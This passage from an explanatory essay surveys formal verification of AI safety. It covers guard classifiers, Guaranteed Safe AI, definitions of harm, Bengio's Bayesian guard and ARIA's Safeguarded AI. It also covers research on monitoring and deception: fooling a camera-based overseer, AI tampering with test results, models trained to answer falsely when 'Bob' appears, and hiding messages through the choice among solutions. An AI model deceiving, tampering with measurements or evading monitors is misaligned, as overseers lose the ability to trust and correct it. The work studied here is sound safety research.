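In the AgentSpec experiment, for example, the number of false alarms depends on whose definition of "risky" one uses. The test's designers had classed all 25 categories of instruction as risky. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs that their rules had flagged and judged 58 of them harmless. Those 58 were all the flagged programs in four categories, including one about unsafe ways of loading stored data. They judged none of the flagged programs in the other categories harmless.

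In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues measured how much such disagreement affects a classifier's score. One task was recognizing toxic online comments, which several annotators had labeled. Researchers normally combine the annotators' labels into one and treat the result as the truth. Scored this way, the classifier had an AUC of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.73 when Gordon and colleagues instead compared the classifier's outputs with each annotator's own opinion, after correcting for people who give inconsistent answers to the same question.

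Training cannot close that gap completely. If three of five annotators call a comment harmful and two don't, any yes-or-no label contradicts at least two of them. This undermines the inequality that bounds a verified system's risk by the chance of a wrong label, because the inequality assumes that each input has a true label. A guard that matches the majority label 99% of the time may disagree with a particular user far more than 1% of the time.

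One reply is to give up the yes-or-no label. A classifier can instead estimate what share of people would call a message harmful, and its error can be measured again by checking the estimate against a survey. The rule might then block any message that more than 30% of people consider harmful. Logic can handle such values; for example, *PL-Guard* (2026) writes its policies in ProbLog, the probabilistic language behind DeepProbLog, and aims to follow the policy without refusing more requests than necessary. A developer can also keep a separate label for each group of users and require the guard to satisfy all of them.

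This works for measurement, but it has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the population and the threshold, and the outcome of many cases depends on those choices. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the classifier lacks information, such as whether a number in an email is a patient's record or a part number, or that the facts are clear but people are evenly split on the label. The classifier should look for more information in the first case, but more information won't help in the second. Graded labels are also harder to combine. If 30% of people call a message private and 30% call it harmful, the share who call it both could be anything from zero to 30%, depending on how much the two groups overlap, but a program that treats the labels as independent calculates 9%.

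A company can instead define the term itself. It might count as "private" any message with a home address, an identity number or a medical record, whatever its users think. Bayless and colleagues similarly say that only people with authority can determine the intended meaning of an ambiguous policy. Once the definition is set, testers can measure errors against it, and disagreement among annotators matters only where they read it differently. This is probably the best option for most companies, but it narrows the guarantee to what the definition covers, as would any formal definition of harm. For example, an agent could forward a colleague's account of a divorce without breaking the rule, if the account contained no address, identity number or medical record.

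## Proposals to verify AI against a model of the world

The guards for software agents check actions against rules that a company has written for its own business. Some researchers want a much broader guarantee, a proof that an advanced AI system will not cause serious harm, whatever task it gets. Such a proof needs a model of everything relevant that the system can affect, a predicate for harm that applies beyond one company's rules, and a way to decide when that predicate is true.

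### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a family of such proposals a common name and structure. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may overlook a failure that an attacker later finds. As a comparison, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

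The design has three parts. The world model takes a state and an action and returns the possible probabilities for the next state and for what the system will observe. These can be ranges. If the chance that a person steps in front of a warehouse robot lies somewhere between 1% and 5%, the guarantee has to hold for every value in between. The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies only if the result is acceptable. In symbols, the guarantee is a statement about

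ψ(π, m),

where ψ is the specification, π the policy and m the world model. Cameras and classifiers enter this formula only as m describes them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide. Specifications run from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete account of everything people might want). At level 4, the rules are in logic, but neural networks called learned labeling functions link some of the human concepts in the rules to physical states.

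According to the paper, "harm" is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of such a system. "Harm" is also vague, because people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match people's judgment in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes against it. This happened with robots that learned to look successful to a vision-language model.

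Learning the specification from human choices is difficult because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, do not uniquely determine a person's preferences. The same kind of ambiguity allows reasoning shortcuts.

Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that distribution shift will happen, since powerful AI will itself create new situations. They use this as an argument against relying on tests, but it applies equally to any part of the world model or specification that a network learned from past data. They respond by including the doubt in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As with a classifier's miss rate, even a small ε greatly weakens the guarantee over a long enough run, and designers still have to find out how large ε is.

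### A formal definition of harm

Some researchers have tried to define "harm" precisely using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others, which can be used to calculate what would have happened if a variable had been different. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern based a definition on such models in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, summarize a simplified version.

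The definition adds two things to a causal model. Each outcome gets a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each situation gets a default utility, which represents what a person could normally expect. An event then causes harm if

1. the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and
2. a different event in its place would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI system at a clinic chooses drug A, and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.6. Drug B would have led to 0.9.

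| Default utility | What it stands for | Did choosing A cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The patient's health before treatment | No |
| 0.8 | The usual result of competent care | Yes |

The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. Without it, a stranger who does not give you money would count as harming you. But the result in the table depends entirely on a number that the definition takes as given.

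The phrase "would have led to" also needs care, because an act can harm someone who would have been hurt anyway. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian has harmed her even if a second careless driver would have hit her a moment later. Halpern's theory of causation handles such cases by holding some of the actual facts fixed while varying others.

The definition also needs a causal model that includes the person at risk, as the Cruise collision shows. Suppose the pedestrian's utility was 0.4 if the car stayed where it was after the impact and 0.2 if it dragged her. With a default utility of 0.4 or more, pulling over counts as causing harm and staying put does not, which is correct. But the car's software was not tracking a person in front of it. In a causal model filled in from the software's object list, both actions lead to the same outcome, so neither counts as causing harm.

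A program that applies the definition needs the causal equations, the utilities, the default, and the true values of the variables. People may disagree about the utilities and the default, just as annotators disagree about toxic comments. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show that adding up everyone's expected harm, the obvious way to extend the definition to a whole society, can give unacceptable answers. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" but say that putting it into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

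### Blocking actions with too high a probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that uses many theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far, instead of requiring a single correct model. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

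Suppose three theories make the following predictions about an action.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 1.4%, so a guard with a 2% limit would allow the action. But if C is true, the action is very likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a cautious theory that is still plausible, and use its prediction instead of the average.

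The guard can ignore theories whose probability is below a cutoff. For data that arrive in any order, the proposed cutoff rests on a theorem about Bayesian updating. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting probability. If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, the guard can ignore theories below 0.5%. Theory C is above that cutoff, so the bound on the chance of harm is 90% and the guard blocks the action. If the true theory started at one in a million, the guard would have to consider theories with a probability of one in 20 million. Some of those will predict disaster from almost any action, so the guard will block nearly every action, which is a stuck state like those of the taxiing aircraft. Nobody knows the right starting probability, so the designer has to choose the cutoff.

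The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the guard computes the probabilities exactly. A real guard would approximate them with a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation, but Bengio and colleagues say that turning the theorem into a working guard is still an open problem.

Bengio has since founded an organization to build such a system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that the nonprofit LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The governments of Canada and Germany have provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case, a structured argument for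 why a system is safe. LawZero's system would monitor other AI models, evaluate what they are about to do and block some of it, without pursuing goals of its own. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that researchers were still building the honest AI meant to serve as the guardrail.

### The objection, step by step

Critics of these proposals argue that the proofs cannot support the guarantees people want from them. The argument has four steps:

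1. A proof concerns the variables of a model.
2. Those variables tell us about real safety only if they match the world.
3. For a predicate such as "harm", the match has to be learned from data or judged by people.
4. Nobody can therefore be more confident in the guarantee than in the match.

Step 1 follows from the definition, since ψ(π, m) contains only a policy and a model. Engineering practice also fits Step 1. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to search part of its computer design for errors. The search covered every permitted input but proved nothing about the parachute or the ground.

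Step 2 applies to machines as well as to words. A proof about a DNA synthesizer protects a laboratory only if the laboratory's own synthesizer has the circuits the proof describes, and checking this could require taking the machine apart.

Step 3 is true of "harm" in general but not of every safety predicate. A program can read the amount of a bank transfer directly, and a thermometer can show whether a tank is above 80°C.

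Step 4 needs a more careful wording, because a system can be safe even if its model is wrong. Let q be the probability that the model and its labels match the world closely enough for the proof to apply. If the proof then ensures safety,

P(safe) = q + (1 − q) × P(safe if there is no match).

If q, the probability of a match, is 90%, the proof alone supports 90% confidence that the system is safe. If tests suggest that the system would be safe half the time even without a match, the total rises to 95%. The objection therefore limits how much confidence the proof can provide, but it doesn't show that the proof is useless or that other evidence can't add to it.

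Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that their guarantees are relative to a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) is a detailed reply to critics. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, points out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. That is a fair point when comparing approaches, but it doesn't raise q, which Ammann tries to do in the other replies.

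### Models that err on the safe side

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. If the model's range always includes what happens, a proof that covers the whole range also covers reality. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation.

This weakens step 2, which now requires only that the label never miss a real danger. False alarms are acceptable, though they make the system less useful. Hunt and colleagues' braking rule works this way, with a margin ε for errors in the measured distance.

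Knowing that the range is wide enough is much harder when the harm is to living things. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that would approve a DNA sequence for synthesis only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a bound. Critics answer that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which researchers chose for its simplicity, whereas a person has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

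Ammann replies that, to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins can let it in by interacting with a protein on the surface of human cells. This would not require predicting how often a patient will cough. Simulating a patch of membrane 100 nanometers in radius is a far smaller task than simulating a body. Ammann accepts that requiring this guarantee would also block some useful gene therapies.

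The example shows how an over-approximation can make an impossible calculation merely difficult, and also where one can fail. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only the bare proteins could wrongly treat them as safe. The rule also covers only infection by viruses, while the specification in the 2024 paper includes toxic chemicals and other dangerous substances. A biologist can widen the rule each time an omission is discovered, but no proof within the model will reveal one.

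In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro, another co-author, describes a simpler scheme. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would refuse all others. Membership in the list is an exact predicate, so a proof about the machine could be very strong. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, but it could spend months on each one and consult anyone it likes. However, nobody could synthesize a new sequence until the board had approved it.

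Another reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, since Ammann presents the method as suitable for AI that may be able to manipulate people. Part of Ammann's answer is to avoid the predicate "manipulative". If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one, the AI can either give that solution or decline. Its choice conveys at most one bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. But most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, and a choice among 1,000 can convey about 10 bits. Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits where requiring a unique solution is impractical.

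### Weighing many models

Another reply is to avoid relying on a single model. Bengio and colleagues' guard does this, as does a proposal in the 2024 paper to learn a distribution of world models from data. If theories imply different things about past events, the evidence will fit the better ones more closely.

Evidence cannot separate theories that agree on all of it. Suppose one theory says that an action injures people and another says only that it leads to reports of injury. Every injury in the data came with a report, and every report with an injury. By Bayes' rule,

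new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory 1 ÷ probability of the data under theory 2).

The fraction equals 1, so the odds never change, however much data of this kind arrives.

As long as the injury theory and the reports theory both remain plausible, a cautious guard blocks any action that would be harmful under either one, including an action that would injure people and suppress the reports. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data would settle on one theory without any warning. The guard's protection depends on someone having put the injury theory on the list and given it a reasonable starting probability. If every theory on the list equates harm with reports of harm, the guard will be confident in a wrong definition of harm.

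### Models that people can read

Dalrymple and colleagues give higher safety levels to world models that experts have fully audited than to a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands. Ammann adds that a written specification lets outsiders find gaps, and that narrow AI systems can help by generating surprising consequences of a draft.

Reading a model is a good way to find what it leaves out. An auditor of the homework policy in AWS's example would probably notice that it has no variable for a fake doctor's note. But reading the model reveals little about whether a neural network sets a variable's value correctly. The concepts in bottleneck models also had readable names, which didn't guarantee that the networks had learned those concepts.

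Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving that behavior unspecified, so that the verifier has to check the system against everything a person might do. This works for a robot that keeps its distance from people. But a person might do something harmful with advice, so the verifier would approve very little from a system that gives it.

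As AI makes proofs easier to produce, reading the specifications and assumptions behind them becomes more important. Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that, as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis describes tools that would help people examine those assumptions by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. It also asks how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system they are dealing with.

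### Narrow domains with good instruments

Ammann's most convincing reply to step 3 is to choose domains where that step doesn't apply. In the post, Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says it is not promising for chatbots.

The specification for an electrical grid may require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The meter that measures the frequency can fail, as the gauge on the water tank did, but engineers can establish a bound on its error by comparing it with a better meter. They can't do the same for harm, because nobody has a reference instrument for it.

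Even for a power grid, a proof about frequency covers only the part of safety that engineers already know how to specify as a frequency. The controller's decisions could still harm people, though the proof may provide most of what a grid operator needs.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. The objection is partly right, since a verified grid controller does not make a chatbot safer. However, as Ammann points out, a secure grid would be harder for a rogue AI or a criminal using AI to attack. Ammann does not present the approach as a complete solution to AI risk.

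A guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring a system while it runs can reveal that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Ammann describes monitors that compare observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a cautious backup when the two diverge. Such a monitor reduces the damage from a bad model, but only if the sensors register the difference.

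### Safeguarded AI's move to software

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, has moved toward a narrow domain. The £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets a powerful AI's output reach the world only after checking a proof that the output is safe. ARIA planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

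In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency would not award the £18 million set aside for developing specialized AI. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to the mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and made Ammann the program's director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The May 2026 thesis says that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

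By late 2026, the program's main application was cybersecurity. On its current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The program is due to end in late 2027. Some work on broader questions continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world.

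ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software offers. Labeling is also much easier for software. Whether a program writes outside its permitted memory is a fact about the program, so it can be proved without a classifier. An earlier US program showed the value of such proofs when verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. The proofs still depend on physical assumptions, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting flaws in the hardware.

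### When the judges see only what the camera shows

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need one. This is plausible, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read. One would then have to find the part of it that corresponds to "somebody got hurt".

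Christiano, Cotra and Xu at the Alignment Research Center studied this problem in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned to predict what the vault's camera will record after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and choose the actions that appear to keep the diamond safe. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, because the picture affects what the camera records, but the people watching would see a diamond.

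One possible remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions. People supply the answers for cases in which they are sure what happened. A reporter could score perfectly on those cases by translating the AI's knowledge into an answer, but it could also do so by working out what a person would conclude from the video.

| Case | Diamond | Video | Translator's answer | Imitator's answer |
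|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Thief ignores the camera | Gone | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Thief puts up a picture | Gone | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The two differ only in the last row, and people cannot label that row correctly if the trick works. If such a case gets into the training data, it will be labeled "safe", and training will favor the imitator. This makes the problem harder than the reasoning shortcuts in digit addition, which a researcher can remove by looking at an image and labeling it.

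Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favor the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. One way is to prefer the simpler reporter, but if the AI's internal picture of the world is very different from a person's, translating it may be more complicated than imitating the person. Another is to give the people better cameras and AI assistants, which would expose many tricks. The reporter could then learn to imitate the better-equipped people, who could still be fooled by tricks their equipment can't detect. They did not find a method that works in the worst case. They also did not show that every reporter will become an imitator, and in practice a translator may well be easier to learn.

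The same problem affects a specification that defines harm by human judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining it by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, which is reasonable if those people know everything relevant. A classifier trained on the verdicts of people who saw a video may instead learn to recognize what looks harmful on video. A verifier could then prove that the probability of harm is low even though the system has found a plan whose harm the camera does not show. A monitor that compared the predicted video with the recorded one would find no difference, because neither would show the harm.

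### Experiments on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of a version of this problem. It uses four text datasets, in which each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one dataset, the outcome is that a diamond is still in its vault. In another, the outcome is that a computer program works, and the measurements are its test results, which the program may have tampered with.

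A language model first learned to predict the measurements. A detector then had to separate real successes from tampering among the cases in which every measurement was positive. For training, it had true answers only for simpler cases without tampering, though some detectors could also learn from failed tampering in the datasets, where the measurements disagreed. Several methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. These results are encouraging for a monitor that adds to other evidence, but they are far from the error rate that a proof would need.

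In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal values to test whether the right answer was still there. It usually was, and the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

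These models therefore still represented the truth in a usable form while giving false answers, and a probe trained on easy questions could partly recover it on harder ones. In both experiments, though, the researchers had designed the deception themselves and could check the detectors against known answers. A probe that works in the "Bob" experiment may not detect a deceptive plan that a more capable system found while optimizing against its monitors.

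### World models with a measured error

Researchers are trying to measure how much a learned world model differs from its environment, so that a verifier can allow for the difference. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes an agent that improves its model, checks it against a specification and estimates its error while it continues to learn. The paper is a research agenda, parts of which build on earlier methods.

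The central quantity is the abstraction error, which measures how much a learned model's predictions change because it compresses the environment into a smaller set of states. If the model's and the environment's probabilities for any next event differ by at most ε on average at each step, their probabilities for any event over n steps differ by at most nε. For example, if ε is 0.1% and a verifier finds a 1% collision risk in the model over 20 steps, the risk in the environment is at most 3%.

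The average depends on where the agent goes, as the error rates of the taxiing aircraft did. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it discovers a shortcut that looks attractive and that the model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has rarely been there and never met one. If the error is 50% in the shortcut and zero elsewhere, and the robot spent 1% of its training steps there, the measured average is 0.5%, which adds 10 percentage points to the risk over 20 steps. If a new policy spends half its steps in the shortcut, the average error is 25% and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

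Delgrange describes current estimates of this error as conservative and often based on fixed data or fully explored environments. The paper proposes updating them locally as the agent learns, and marking routes like the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The robot would then stay in the corridor or explore carefully. For errors in predicting movement, this is better than using one average for the whole warehouse, and it could supply the ε of Dalrymple and colleagues.

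The error measured in Delgrange's framework shows how closely a model matches the source it is compared with. The framework can use a simulator instead of equations for the environment, and a simulator can record every collision correctly. In a real warehouse, the record of collisions would come from sensors and incident reports. If a robot runs over a worker's foot, the sensors miss it, and the model predicts no collision, then the model matches the record and the measured error for that event is zero.
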